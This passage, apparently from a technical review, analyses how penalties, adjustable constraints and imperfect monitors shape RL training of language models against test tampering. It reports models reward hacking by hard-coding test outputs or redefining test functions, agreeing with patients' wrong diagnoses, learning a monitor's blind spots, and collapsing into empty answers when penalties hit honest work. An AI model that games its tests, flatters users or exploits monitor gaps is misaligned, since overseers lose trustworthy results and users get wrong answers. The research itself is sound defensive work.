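| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.651 |
| GRPO, any violation sets the reward to zero | 80.0% | 0.612 |
| GRPO, better of two sets of fixed weights | 76.5% | 0.623 |
| GRPO with adjustable λ | 92.8% | 0.774 |
| PPO with adjustable λ | 89.1% | 0.737 |

PPO, an older training algorithm that learns its own baseline, reached only 0.589 with the reward that falls to zero, so the adjustable λ helped both algorithms. Girgis and colleagues tried only two sets of fixed weights, and a longer search might have found better ones. The best model missed its 99 percent target for the drivable area by six points and made slightly less progress along the route than before. *SafeDojo* (2026) has since built on the method to train robots.

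On school mathematics problems, the team made short answers the goal and correct answers a constraint. The 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7 percent right, using an average of 257 tokens per answer. A rival method that pursued the same goals without enforcing limits cut the average to 127 tokens, but only 76.8 percent of its answers were right.

In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that reads images and text, under two limits, each with its own multiplier. The model could help with at most a set share of harmful requests and refuse at most 10 percent of harmless ones. The limit on refusals is an adjustable version of the earlier penalty for refusing, so the designer no longer has to guess the penalty's size. Han varied the limit on harmful help and also tried two fixed penalties.

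| Limit or fixed penalty | λ for harm at the end | Harmful help on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.2% |
| Limit of 20% | 0 | 12.0% |
| Limit of 10% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Limit of 5% | 3.78, still rising | 6.5% |
| Fixed λ = 2 | 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed λ = 1.42 | 1.42 | 12.0% |

The limits apply to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty. Under the 5 percent limit, the estimated rate on these prompts was still 9 percent when training ended after 80 steps. Under the 10 percent limit, λ rose to 2.0 before settling at 1.42, yet a fixed penalty of 1.42 did almost nothing. This fits the running example, in which a penalty equal to the price gives training no reason to prefer compliance. Copying the final λ from one run to use as a fixed penalty in the next would therefore be a mistake.

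The table reports one run per row, and the runs vary a lot. When Han repeated the 10 percent limit with two other random seeds, harmful help fell from 10.8 to 5.1 percent with one but only from 10.0 to 9.8 percent with the other. A later version, with a corrected scorer and a different advantage calculation, gave steadier results. Its harmful help averaged 4.8 percent over three seeds, compared with 8.9 percent for standard GRPO, and was lower with every seed. Instructing the model to decline harmful requests, with no training, gave a rate of 5.0 percent, but the model then refused 25 percent of a set of harmless requests that looked risky, compared with 4 percent for the trained version.

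A designer can also apply a limit without training. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and a scorer picks one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) scores each answer by its reward minus λ times its cost, and finds λ by solving a convex problem in one variable. Finding λ should take much less compute than a training run, though the model has to write N answers for every request.

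### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues first required every response to meet their constraint, then relaxed this to a requirement on the average, because it is hard to guarantee that every response complies when training with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many other works make the same change. If the cost model gives safe responses negative scores, nine responses at −1 can offset one at +9. Counting violations as 0 or 1 prevents this, but it treats trivial and disastrous violations alike.

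A limit on the average violation rate also doesn't restrict where the violations fall. Under a 10 percent limit, the best policy tampers where it gains the most from doing so, which may mean tampering on all of the hardest tasks.

The most serious gap in a limit on average cost is that it can allow rare, severe violations. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database once in 10,000 sessions, and the designer assigns each deletion a cost of 100. Deletions then add only 0.01 to the average cost, well within a limit of 0.1. The designer can set a separate, much lower limit on deletions, but λ reacts only to violations that appear in the samples. Han's training steps used 32 responses each, and if one response in 10,000 involved a deletion, 99.7 percent of such steps would contain none. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* still limits the average, on the grounds that a limit on every response would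 make training brittle by making it depend on the single worst one.

A constraint also needs a cost function, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that this can be as hard to specify as a reward. For the coding model, the cost function is the same monitor that a fixed penalty would use, so it makes the same errors. If the monitor flags 30 percent of honest attempts and the constraint allows flags on at most 10 percent of tasks, the best policy is to refuse two tasks in three.

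### Penalty, price or removal

Sometimes the designer can remove the undesired option instead of penalizing it. If the scoring software restores the original test files before running them, the model gains nothing by editing them, and the designer needs no λ. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend building a requirement into the system where its structure allows.

| Approach | What the designer has to know | Where it suits |
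|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | An upper bound on the reward gap, and the monitor's error rates | A limit of zero, with few false alarms |
| Adjustable price | The acceptable rate, and how to measure it | A limit above zero, with an unknown reward gap |
| Removal | Every route to the undesired result, and how to close it without blocking honest work | Files, permissions and network access under the designer's control |

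Removal is the most reliable of these for the routes it covers. Restoring the test files doesn't stop a program from exiting early with a success code, and it interferes if the task is to write new tests. It also gives the model little training against tampering, which matters if the model later works in a system where it can edit the files.

Ramirez and colleagues would use fixed penalties only for preferences and constraints for anything non-negotiable. Their best reason is accountability, since anyone can check a stated limit against the finished model, while a developer can quietly lower a penalty weight and call it tuning. But a designer can publish a limit and check it with either method. For tampering, where the limit is zero, a fixed penalty with a comfortable margin is simpler than a constraint and avoids oscillation, provided the monitor rarely flags honest work.

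The adjustable price is more useful than a fixed penalty for refusals, because the designer can name an acceptable refusal rate but has no good way to guess the penalty that would produce it. A λ that never stops rising also gives a warning that a fixed penalty doesn't. It often means that the model cannot meet the limit, and the designer then has to check whether the limit, the monitor or the task is at fault.

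## How the training algorithm changes what a penalty does

Whether a designer fixes λ or lets it adjust, λ does not reach the model directly, because the training algorithm first turns every score into an advantage. GRPO does this by subtracting the group's mean score from each output's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. That division causes most of the surprising effects of penalties. For example, a penalty of 10 can end up with the same force as one of 1.1.

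### When a larger penalty adds nothing

Suppose a bug is so hard that every honest attempt fails and scores 0. In a group of eight sessions, two tamper with the tests and six work honestly. The monitor catches both cases of tampering, so each scores 1 − λ after the penalty. The group mean is (1 − λ)/4, so each tampering session's score differs from the mean by ¾(1 − λ). The standard deviation is 0.433|1 − λ|. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation cancels the size of 1 − λ, so the result depends only on its sign.

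| λ | Tampering nets | Advantage of tampering | Advantage of an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 10 | −9.0 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

A penalty of 0.9 is as useless here as no penalty, and a penalty of 10 achieves no more than one of 1.1. (Software that divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation gives 1.62 instead of 1.73.) *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss of information when designers add several rewards together. In a group of two, scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 2, even though a 2 may mean that the output met both criteria and a 1 that it met only one.

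The division also limits the effect of any single penalty. No advantage in a group of G can fall below −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 for a group of eight and −3.87 for a group of 16. Becker's cheap policy of rare checks and enormous fines therefore fails. Suppose that half of a group of 16 tampers and earns 1.0 each, while the other half works honestly and earns 0.4 each. The monitor checks one session in a hundred and deducts 61 if it finds tampering. Honest work has the higher expected payoff, 0.40 against 0.39. But in 92 percent of such groups the monitor catches nobody, and every tampering session gets an advantage of +1. When it catches one, that session gets −3.87 and the seven others that tampered get +0.28 each. Averaged over all such groups, tampering still has an advantage of about +0.9.

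Some training methods leave out the division. Without it, tampering's advantage in the group of eight is −0.075 at λ = 1.1 and −6.75 at λ = 10, and the updates again follow net payoff on average. The rare, enormous penalty would then work in principle, but it would produce rare, enormous updates that could destabilise training. In an experiment on tool use, Liu and colleagues found that leaving out the division did not help overall. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as it did with the division, but it failed to learn the required format.

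### When a larger penalty does harm

Now take an easier bug. One session tampers, three honest attempts succeed and score 1.0, and four fail and score 0.

| λ | Tampering | Honest success | Honest failure | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | −1.89 | +1.13 | −0.38 | 1.51 |
| 5 | −2.52 | +0.73 | +0.08 | 0.65 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.56 | +0.24 | 0.32 |

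Raising λ from 2 to 10 strengthens the push against tampering by 38 percent but cuts the advantage gap between a successful repair and a failed one by 79 percent. Above λ = 4, the tampering session pulls the mean reward below zero, and training makes failed repairs more likely. Successful repairs still gain more than failed ones, but the model learns the difference much more slowly.

Girgis and colleagues give the general formula. When a designer combines task reward and penalty before normalising, the penalty's effective weight is

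$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S},$$

where σ_C is the standard deviation of the flags in the group and σ_S that of the combined scores. The task reward's weight changes in the same way. In the example, the fivefold increase in λ raises the penalty's effective weight from 1.00 to 1.05 and lowers the task reward's from 0.76 to 0.16. An adjustable λ suffers too, because each increase meant to enforce one limit also weakens the task reward and any other limits.

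The damage fades as tampering becomes rare. If the model tampers in one session in eight, 66 percent of groups of eight sessions contain some tampering. If it tampers in one in a hundred, only 8 percent do, and λ has no effect in the remaining groups. But false alarms from the monitor prevent this recovery. At a false alarm rate of 30 percent, 94 percent of groups contain a flag even if the model never tampers.

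### Groups in which every output scores alike

If the model tampers in all eight sessions and the monitor catches it every time, every score is 1 − λ. The mean is also 1 − λ, so every advantage is zero. The penalty therefore has no effect at any λ, even though the model's behaviour is at its worst.

Li and Shi analyse such cases through the variance of the scores within a group, which is the square of the standard deviation. Let O be the task reward and V equal 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise. For a penalty, their decomposition becomes

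$$\text{Var}(O - \lambda V) \;=\; \text{Var}(O) + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(V) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(O, V).$$

The covariance, Cov, measures whether flagged outputs tend to get higher task rewards. If the monitor flags every output or none, the last two terms are zero and λ drops out. If the task rewards are also all equal, there is no learning signal.

The variance can also be zero when the outputs differ. On the hard bug, only tampering earned reward, so all three statistics equal 0.1875 and the total is 0.1875(1 − λ)², which is zero at λ = 1. Xiaomi's method of setting a confirmed shortcut's reward to zero has this effect on any task where all honest attempts fail. The shortcut then scores the same as an honest failure, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. To make the shortcut rarer on such tasks, a designer has to score it below an honest failure.

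A penalty can supply the variation that the task reward lacks. If every attempt in a group fails to fix a bug but some also delete files, a penalty for deletion still gives the model something to learn from. In Li and Shi's software repair runs, the model solved almost nothing, and when trained on the outcome alone it stayed at about 1.5 productive actions per session throughout. With penalties and credits, the number rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. Partial credit for each test passed would probably not have helped, because a larger model passed none of the target tests in 156 attempts at similar bugs.

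On a set of file-handling tasks, 65 percent of training steps had no signal when only the outcome counted. DAPO, a method that discards groups with uniform results and samples new ones, reduced the share to 54 percent but generated 5.6 times as many sessions. Penalties and credits for individual actions reduced it to 8 percent without extra sampling.

If the model tampers in every session of a group, a larger λ can't help, and the group needs a session without tampering. One honest failure grouped with seven caught cases of tampering would have an advantage of +2.65 at any λ above 1. If the model never works honestly, the designer has to supply an example of honest work, as Li and Shi did with their scripted demonstration.

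*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the effect of training depends on how often a model already produces the rewarded output. Models were rewarded only for producing a particular film quote. A model that produced it in 3.52 percent of outputs before training reached 99.9 percent, one that started at 0.48 percent reached 10 percent, and one that started at zero stayed at zero. Partial credit for similar text raised the second model to 48.8 percent but did not help the third. These were different models, so their starting probabilities may not explain the whole difference in results.

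### Normalising the penalty separately

Li and Shi, Girgis and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all use a similar remedy. They normalise the task reward and the penalty separately within each group and only then combine them:

$$A_i = \frac{O_i - \text{mean}(O)}{\text{std}(O)} \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{V_i - \text{mean}(V)}{\text{std}(V)}.$$

In the group with one tampering session and three successes, the gap between success and failure is now 2.00 at every λ. At λ = 2, the tampering session gets an advantage of −4.29, a success gets +1.76 and a failure gets −0.24. Liu and colleagues then rescale the advantages across the whole batch, so a very large λ can still shrink the gap, but a heavy penalty in a single group no longer shrinks that group's gap on its own.

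They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, normalising the rewards separately consistently produced higher scores on both. When they trained on mathematics with a length limit, correctness began to fall after about 400 steps of ordinary GRPO but kept rising with their method. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar problem with two rewards on different scales. When the two were added before normalising, one had roughly ten times as much influence on the update as the other, and accuracy fell. None of these rewards penalised misconduct, so the driving experiments by Girgis and colleagues are closer to the coding case.

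The disadvantage is that λ is no longer in units of reward, and the net payoff condition no longer gives its threshold. Tampering still falls below honest failure at λ = 1 on the hard bug, but it does so at 0.66 on the easier one, because dividing by a rare flag's small standard deviation gives that flag more weight. A lone false alarm gets the same extra weight. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the method still amounts to weighting the rewards, so conflicting goals can interfere with each other in the update.

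Weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than another. Liu and colleagues found that a model then often pursues the easier goal, whatever the weights. They recommend giving the easier goal's reward only when the harder goal's reward reaches a set level. The coding model can easily avoid a flag by refusing, so a designer could reward an unflagged session only if the tests pass. Refusing would then earn nothing, though tampering that escapes the monitor would still earn the reward.

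### Reward floors

Some reward functions never go below a minimum, usually zero. Clay and colleagues used such a floor when they trained a model on a single competition mathematics problem. A grading model gave partial credit for correct steps. The reward function took off 0.3 if the output went round in circles without reaching the answer, and 0.5 if it did not end with an answer in the required box. For an output that breaks both rules, the reward is

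$$r = \max(0,\; \text{base} - 0.3 - 0.5).$$

An output with a base reward of 0 loses nothing by breaking both rules. Other outputs lose less than the stated amounts. Partial credit is at most 0.6, so an output without the box scores at most 0.1, and going round in circles then lowers its score by at most 0.1 instead of 0.3. If no output in a group gets partial credit, they all score 0 and the two penalties produce no gradient, although they would otherwise have been the only difference between the scores.

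The training still worked. The model's success rate on the problem rose from 3.9 to 92.2 percent, compared with 10.2 percent when only the final answer earned a reward. But Clay and colleagues did not test the same reward without its floor.

A floor can also be useful, because it stops honest attempts from scoring below a refusal. With the monitor that flags 80 percent of tampering and 30 percent of honest attempts, the plain penalty worked only for λ between 1.2 and 1.33. With a floor at zero, any λ of 1 or more works, because a flagged session then scores zero. Honest work averages 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, tampering averages 0.2 × 1.0, or 0.20, and refusal scores 0.

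The floor has a drawback on bugs where honest attempts always fail. Tampering still averages 0.20 there and honest work scores zero, so tampering has no downside at any λ. Without the floor, a λ above 2 would push tampering below honest failure and make refusal the best option, which the designer would probably accept for such a bug. A floor also removes the penalty for any violation, even a destructive one such as deleting files, in a session that would have scored zero anyway. A designer can avoid this by applying the floor to the task reward and minor deductions first, then subtracting the penalty for serious violations.

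### Outputs that the model rarely samples

Zhao and colleagues designed their method, RePULSe, for the stage at which few groups contain any misbehaviour. The second model, which searches for bad outputs, learns to produce them in proportion to

$$\sigma(y) \;\propto\; \pi(y)\,e^{-k\,r(y)},$$

where π is the current policy, r(y) is the reward and k is a positive constant. The exponential favours low-scoring outputs, and π(y) favours those that the policy might actually produce. Each training step raises the average reward in the usual way and also lowers the probability of outputs drawn from σ, with a weight α. The second model keeps training alongside the first, since the likeliest bad outputs change as the policy improves.

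Zhao and colleagues first tried to treat the bad outputs like any other group, with their own average reward as the baseline. Outputs slightly less bad than the rest then had positive advantages, and the policy quickly learned to produce low-scoring text. The same mechanism made failed repairs more likely at λ = 10. The final method avoids this problem by lowering the probability of every output drawn from σ.

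Beyond the two-word experiment, they trained SmolLM-135M to write up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama-3.2-1B to write up to 100. The 20,000 prompts included ordinary and adversarial ones. They counted an output as bad if a reward model scored it below a cut-off chosen after reading examples. One rival method subtracted an extra penalty that grew exponentially as the score fell. At low rates of bad outputs, RePULSe achieved a better combination of average return and bad-output rate than that method, despite having half as many updates. RePULSe also appeared to make the models harder to attack with automatically optimised prompts, but that test used only ten prompts.

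When training includes a KL penalty, reducing bad outputs with this method still lowers the return (counting that penalty), because the policy with the highest return produces some bad outputs. The weight α controls how much return the method gives up to reduce them. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually found the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average return too much, and lower ones left too many bad outputs.

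These results came from small models and short texts, and training had almost converged in both cases. With a weaker KL penalty, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind rivals that had twice as many updates. A model that already rarely misbehaves may also give the second model too few examples to learn from. This could be a serious obstacle to using the method against test tampering, because completing the tampering takes many correct steps.

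### Which parts of an output the penalty reaches

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, divided by the output's length. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each change, output i contributes

$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}\mid \text{earlier text}),$$

where |o_i| is the number of tokens. If a session reads the bug report, finds the fault, writes a sensible repair and then alters a test, the penalty falls on all four steps. Length also matters. The decision to alter the test receives a tenth of the push in a session of 2,000 tokens that it would receive in one of 200.

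The penalty on innocent steps can often be offset, because those steps also appear in sessions with positive advantages, but whether it is depends partly on λ. Suppose that in the earlier group with three successes, all sessions are equally long, and that the tampering session, all three successes and one failure begin by running the tests, while the other three failures begin by editing code. At λ = 2, the advantages of the five sessions that ran the tests first add up to +1.13, so running the tests first becomes more common. At λ = 10, they add up to −0.71, so it becomes less common, even though every successful session began that way.

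Over many groups, training has no net effect on how often the model takes a harmless step that is equally common in all kinds of session. But a step that often accompanies tampering, such as reading the test files, will become rarer even if it is useful for honest repairs.

Li and Shi reduce this problem by applying the penalty only to the tokens of the offending action, while the task reward still covers the whole session. When they combined the same penalties and credits into one score per session, the model needed twice as many sessions to reach the target success rate on their file-handling tasks. That change also removed the separate normalisation, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from placing the penalty more precisely.

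A designer can place a penalty precisely only if they know which action to blame. Suppose the coding model writes a script early in the session and runs it later to alter the tests. If the monitor flags only the command that runs the script, the penalty doesn't discourage writing it, and the reward for passing the tests reinforces writing it. A penalty on the whole session would have discouraged both writing and running the script.

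## Penalties that depend on an imperfect monitor

The net payoff condition treats the detection rate and the false alarm rate as fixed numbers. In a training run, both depend on the monitor and on the model it judges, which keeps changing. Two teams published experiments on this in 2026. Each trained small coding models against real monitors and repeated most settings at least eight times with different random seeds, because single runs vary widely.

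### How penalty size changed cheating

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, ran the clearest test of penalty size. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on competitive programming problems. The model had up to three turns to pass a few visible tests, and it could not edit the test file. It could still cheat by writing code that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected outputs. Each attempt earned

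$$R - \lambda\psi,$$

where R is 1 if the visible tests passed and 0 otherwise, and ψ is the monitor's score, from 0 for no suspicion to 1 for certainty. The penalty therefore grows with suspicion, instead of applying in full to every flagged attempt.

The HackTrace monitor is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the internal values the model computes as it writes. Jiang and colleagues compared it with a "self-report" monitor, which appends a question about whether the model responded truthfully, fills in the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at that point.

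In one setting, the visible tests for some training problems contained a deliberately wrong answer, so an honest solution always failed and only a shortcut could pass. Every 20 steps, the team gave the model 60 new problems with correct tests, and another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each passing solution had cheated. The table shows averages over the evaluations from step 20 to step 120, with 16 runs for each penalty.

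| λ | Cheating among passes, HackTrace | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace | Cheating among passes, self-report | Honest passes per attempt, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no monitor) | 81.6% | 8.2% | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |

With the HackTrace monitor, a penalty of 0.5 achieved almost nothing, although the monitor recognised the shortcuts well. Jiang and colleagues explain that when λ is 1 or less, a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure. The monitor's average scores during training give these net rewards:

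| Attempt | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut that passes | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Honest solution that passes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Failed attempt | −0.08 | −0.05 |

An honest pass earns the most in both columns, but an honest attempt can fail. If a shortcut always passes, then at λ = 0.5 an honest attempt earns more on average than the shortcut only on problems that the model solves at least 60 percent of the time. At λ = 1 the threshold drops to about 15 percent, which may be why cheating fell so much between the two settings.

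On a problem with wrong tests, honest work never passes, so λ has to be large enough that the shortcut scores lower than a failure. With the scores above, this requires a λ of between 1.2 and 1.4. Jiang and colleagues did not test λ = 2 in this setting. On problems with only correct tests, λ = 2 with the HackTrace monitor reduced cheating to a few percent of passes.

Payoffs do not fully explain these results. At λ = 0.5, the self-report monitor reduced the payoff from each shortcut less than HackTrace did, to 0.66 rather than 0.56, yet there was less cheating in the self-report runs. Jiang and colleagues do not explain why. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two monitors is 8 to 50 percentage points.

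An honest pass can still be an incorrect solution, so Jiang and colleagues also ran 12 hidden tests per problem, which did not affect the reward. With the HackTrace monitor and a λ of 2 or 10, about 16 percent of all attempts were honest and passed the hidden tests too, compared with 3 to 6 percent without a penalty. The stronger penalties therefore removed fake passes and also led the model to solve more problems.

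### What happened in longer runs

Jiang and colleagues continued some runs to step 360. At λ = 1, six runs with the HackTrace monitor stopped cheating altogether on the evaluation problems, with 21.3 percent honest passes over the last hundred steps. Six runs with the self-report monitor still cheated in about half their passes. At λ = 0.5, five HackTrace runs got worse, and cheating reached 94.8 percent of passes between steps 140 and 240.

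The result at λ = 1 is better than expected from the payoffs alone, since a shortcut still scored higher than a failure on average. One possible reason is that the model learned to work honestly on problems it could solve and carried the habit over to others. But the evaluation problems all had correct tests, so the result does not show what the model did when only a shortcut could pass.

At λ = 10, cheating stayed near zero under both monitors, but in ten pairs of runs on problems with correct tests, honest work also nearly disappeared under the self-report monitor. Between steps 120 and 360, honest passes fell from 18.5 to 2.2 percent of attempts under that monitor, and from 24.3 to 21.8 percent under the HackTrace monitor. By the end, the models trained with the self-report monitor submitted an empty answer 90 percent of the time.

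The likely cause is the penalty on honest work. Late in the first 120 steps, an honest pass under the self-report monitor lost 1.99 on average. Since a pass earns only 1, the honest solution netted about −1. Under the HackTrace monitor, it lost 0.05. At λ = 2, honest passes under the self-report monitor lost at most about 0.75 on average, so a pass was still worth something, and those models kept working. (They had 16.8 percent honest passes over the last hundred steps, compared with 21.5 percent under HackTrace.)

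This problem would not have shown up in the usual false alarm rate. Only 2.9 percent of honest passes under the self-report monitor had a suspicion score of 0.5 or more, which suggests a good monitor. But a reward that subtracts 10ψ also penalises mild suspicion, and an average score of 0.2 reduces the reward for honest solutions by an average of 2 points. When the penalty is proportional to a score, f in the net payoff condition has to be the average score of honest work, not the share above a threshold.

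Jiang and colleagues tried three changes to the self-report penalty. The first penalised only suspicion above 0.5, using λ · max(0, ψ − 0.5). Over the last hundred steps, this kept honest passes at 17.1 percent, compared with 6.2 percent under the plain penalty, but cheating rose from 0.6 to 5.2 percent of passes. The second rescaled each score relative to the others in its group of eight attempts. This did not prevent the collapse, and honest passes averaged 2.7 percent over the same steps in the three runs that went that far. The third retrained the self-report monitor on a more complete set of labelled examples. Honest passes then stayed at 26.2 percent, and cheating was 0.5 percent. The collapse therefore came from errors in one version of the monitor, and self-report monitors in general need not cause it.

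The missing labels included many failed shortcuts. For example, a model may delete a failing test and still fail the remaining ones. If the designer trains a monitor only on shortcuts that worked, such an attempt counts as a negative example. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect with *AUC*, the chance that a monitor scores a random shortcut above a random honest attempt at the same problem. Guessing would give 0.5. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained on all shortcut attempts had an AUC of at least 0.94, while those trained only on successful ones had between 0.13 and 0.65. Some of these therefore usually rated a shortcut as more honest than an honest attempt. A penalty based on such a monitor would penalise an honest failure more than a failed shortcut.

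### A prompt that allowed the shortcut

The prompts limit what these experiments can show about ordinary reward hacking. They told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary" and that printing the expected outputs would count as success. With an earlier prompt that only said the tests were read-only, the model never cheated in 160 attempts. When Jiang and colleagues removed the permission and collected 4,000 attempts from the untrained model, it took a shortcut in 0.9 percent of them, compared with about 22 percent under the original prompt.

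A model that takes a shortcut its prompt permits is arguably doing as it was told. The runs therefore show that a penalty can override a written permission, which may be harder or easier than stopping a shortcut the model finds for itself. The permission also made shortcuts common from the start, so the penalty had many more examples to act on than it would have had at a rate of 0.9 percent.

A smaller experiment avoids part of this problem. Jiang and colleagues rebuilt an environment from earlier research in which Qwen3.5-4B saw one test for each problem and received a reward of 1 for passing it, minus a small deduction for long code. Without a monitor, seven of ten runs ended in reward hacking, two solved nothing and one stayed honest. With a self-report penalty at λ = 10, two ended in hacking, one solved nothing and seven stayed honest. The average share of problems where the code also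 passed the hidden tests rose from about 1 to 28.5 percent. However, Jiang and colleagues classified the runs by the gap between visible and hidden test results, so "honest" means only that the gap was small and the model passed some tests.

### Why a less accurate monitor can do better

In the other set of experiments, nothing in the prompt invited the shortcut. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems, which resemble programming interview questions. The model could define its own version of the function that ran the tests, and the scoring software would use it. Code that passed the tests earned a reward of 3.0, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

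To study the effect of accuracy, Wong and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true labels to create monitors that were 90, 70 or 50 percent accurate. They compared these with two realistic kinds of monitor: a *probe*, which is a classifier that reads activations, and a *judge*, which is a language model that reads the answer. Most runs with a simple probe or judge penalty still ended in reward hacking. The monitors with random errors did as well as the probes and judges or better at 70 and 90 percent accuracy, even against those that were more accurate before training.

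Part of the explanation is that how well a monitor deters tampering depends on the difference between its detection rate and its false alarm rate, t − f, rather than on its accuracy. The table gives this difference for the random monitors and for one probe at three thresholds. The last column gives the penalty needed on a problem that the model never solves honestly, where hacking gains 3.0.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Detection rate t | False alarm rate f | t − f | λ must exceed |
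|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 3.75 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 7.5 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 67% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.12 | 25 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 | 7.2 |
| Probe, sensitive threshold | 70% | 88% | 39.7% | 0.48 | 6.2 |

The standard probe is six points more accurate than the 70 percent monitor, but the two are almost equally good at separating hacking from honest work. The sensitive probe is less accurate than the standard one but better at separating hacking from honest work. Its false alarms lower its accuracy a lot because the test set contained many honest answers, but the condition for deterrence does not depend on the share of honest answers.

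The training results are consistent with this. Runs ended in hacking less often when the penalty was heavier or the detection rate was higher, and penalties with a low weight or a low detection rate did not reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues recommend a sensitive monitor, even if it raises many false alarms.

That advice has a limit, because a sensitive monitor also penalises honest work. With the standard penalty of 3.0, the sensitive probe would lower the reward for an average honest attempt by 1.19. A model that solves 20 percent of the problems, as this one did at the start, gets an average reward of 1.1 before penalties, so its average reward for honest work would be slightly below 0. If the monitor does not flag empty answers, the model would then get more reward by submitting one. With one of the strongest penalties, which had twice the standard weight and grew with the monitor's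 score, 40 percent of runs ended with the model giving almost only wrong answers.

Detection and false alarm rates explain only part of the gap between random and realistic monitors, however. The standard probe and the 70 percent monitor had nearly equal t − f, so they should have worked about equally well. Wong and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the pattern of the errors. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, while a realistic monitor misses the same kinds of output every time, creating the blind spots described earlier. Training can also teach a model to evade a monitor that was accurate at the start.

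### When the average payoff misleads

Wong and colleagues use expected rewards to explain why the 90 percent monitor worked. With a penalty of 3.0, hacking earned

$$0.5 + 3.0 - 0.9 \times 3.0 = 0.8.$$

By the time hacking usually broke out, the model solved about 35 percent of problems honestly. An honest attempt then earned

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25.$$

Honest work earns clearly more than hacking, but this result depends on the model's success rate. At 20 percent, the rate before training, an honest attempt earns 0.8, the same as hacking. On a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns 0.2, which is 0.6 less than hacking.

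GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it can reinforce hacking on hard problems even when honest work gets more reward on average across the set. A penalty of 3.0 cancels the entire reward for passing, but it is below the 3.75 needed on the hardest problems.

A designer can raise the average reward for honest work instead of raising the penalty. Wong and colleagues replaced some of the training problems with easier ones, which raised the starting success rate from 20 to 49 percent. Without any monitor, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100 to 60 percent, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. The easier problems reduced the average gain from hacking, which fell from 2.4 to about 1.5. They also gave the model more correct answers to learn from, so the smaller gain may not fully explain the drop in hacking. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems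 changed the results only slightly.

Their medical task shows the same problem with a loophole that earns only partial reward. The model answered patients' questions, half of which suggested a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earned 1.0, and a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. The model still learned to agree with patients who were wrong. Presumably it often did not know the correct answer, so it could either agree and earn 0.5 or disagree and earn 0. In the net payoff condition, R_C is therefore the average reward for an honest attempt. A designer who used the reward for a *correct* answer instead would conclude that compliance already earned more than misbehaviour.

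### Penalising flagged outputs or discarding them

A designer who doubts the monitor can use *screening*, which leaves flagged outputs out of the training update instead of penalising them, so they have no effect on the model's weights.

Suppose the coding model produces ten sessions for one bug. In five it tampers and earns 1.0 each time, and in the other five it works honestly and earns 0.4 on average. The monitor catches four of the five cases of tampering and raises no false alarms.

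| Method | Mean reward of the group | Average distance from mean, tampering | Average distance from mean, honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.7 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Screening | 0.5 | +0.5 (one session left) | −0.1 |
| Penalty of 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Screening removes most of the tampering, but the session that escapes still scores above the mean, so training still makes tampering more likely. The penalty makes it less likely. With screening, a better monitor slows the growth of tampering, and a perfect one stops training from rewarding it. Screening can't make training discourage tampering, however good the monitor is, and it has no penalty λ to raise.

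Screening harms honest work less than a penalty does. If the monitor also flagged 30 percent of honest sessions, screening would waste those samples, but the rest would still earn 0.4 on average. A penalty would lower that average.

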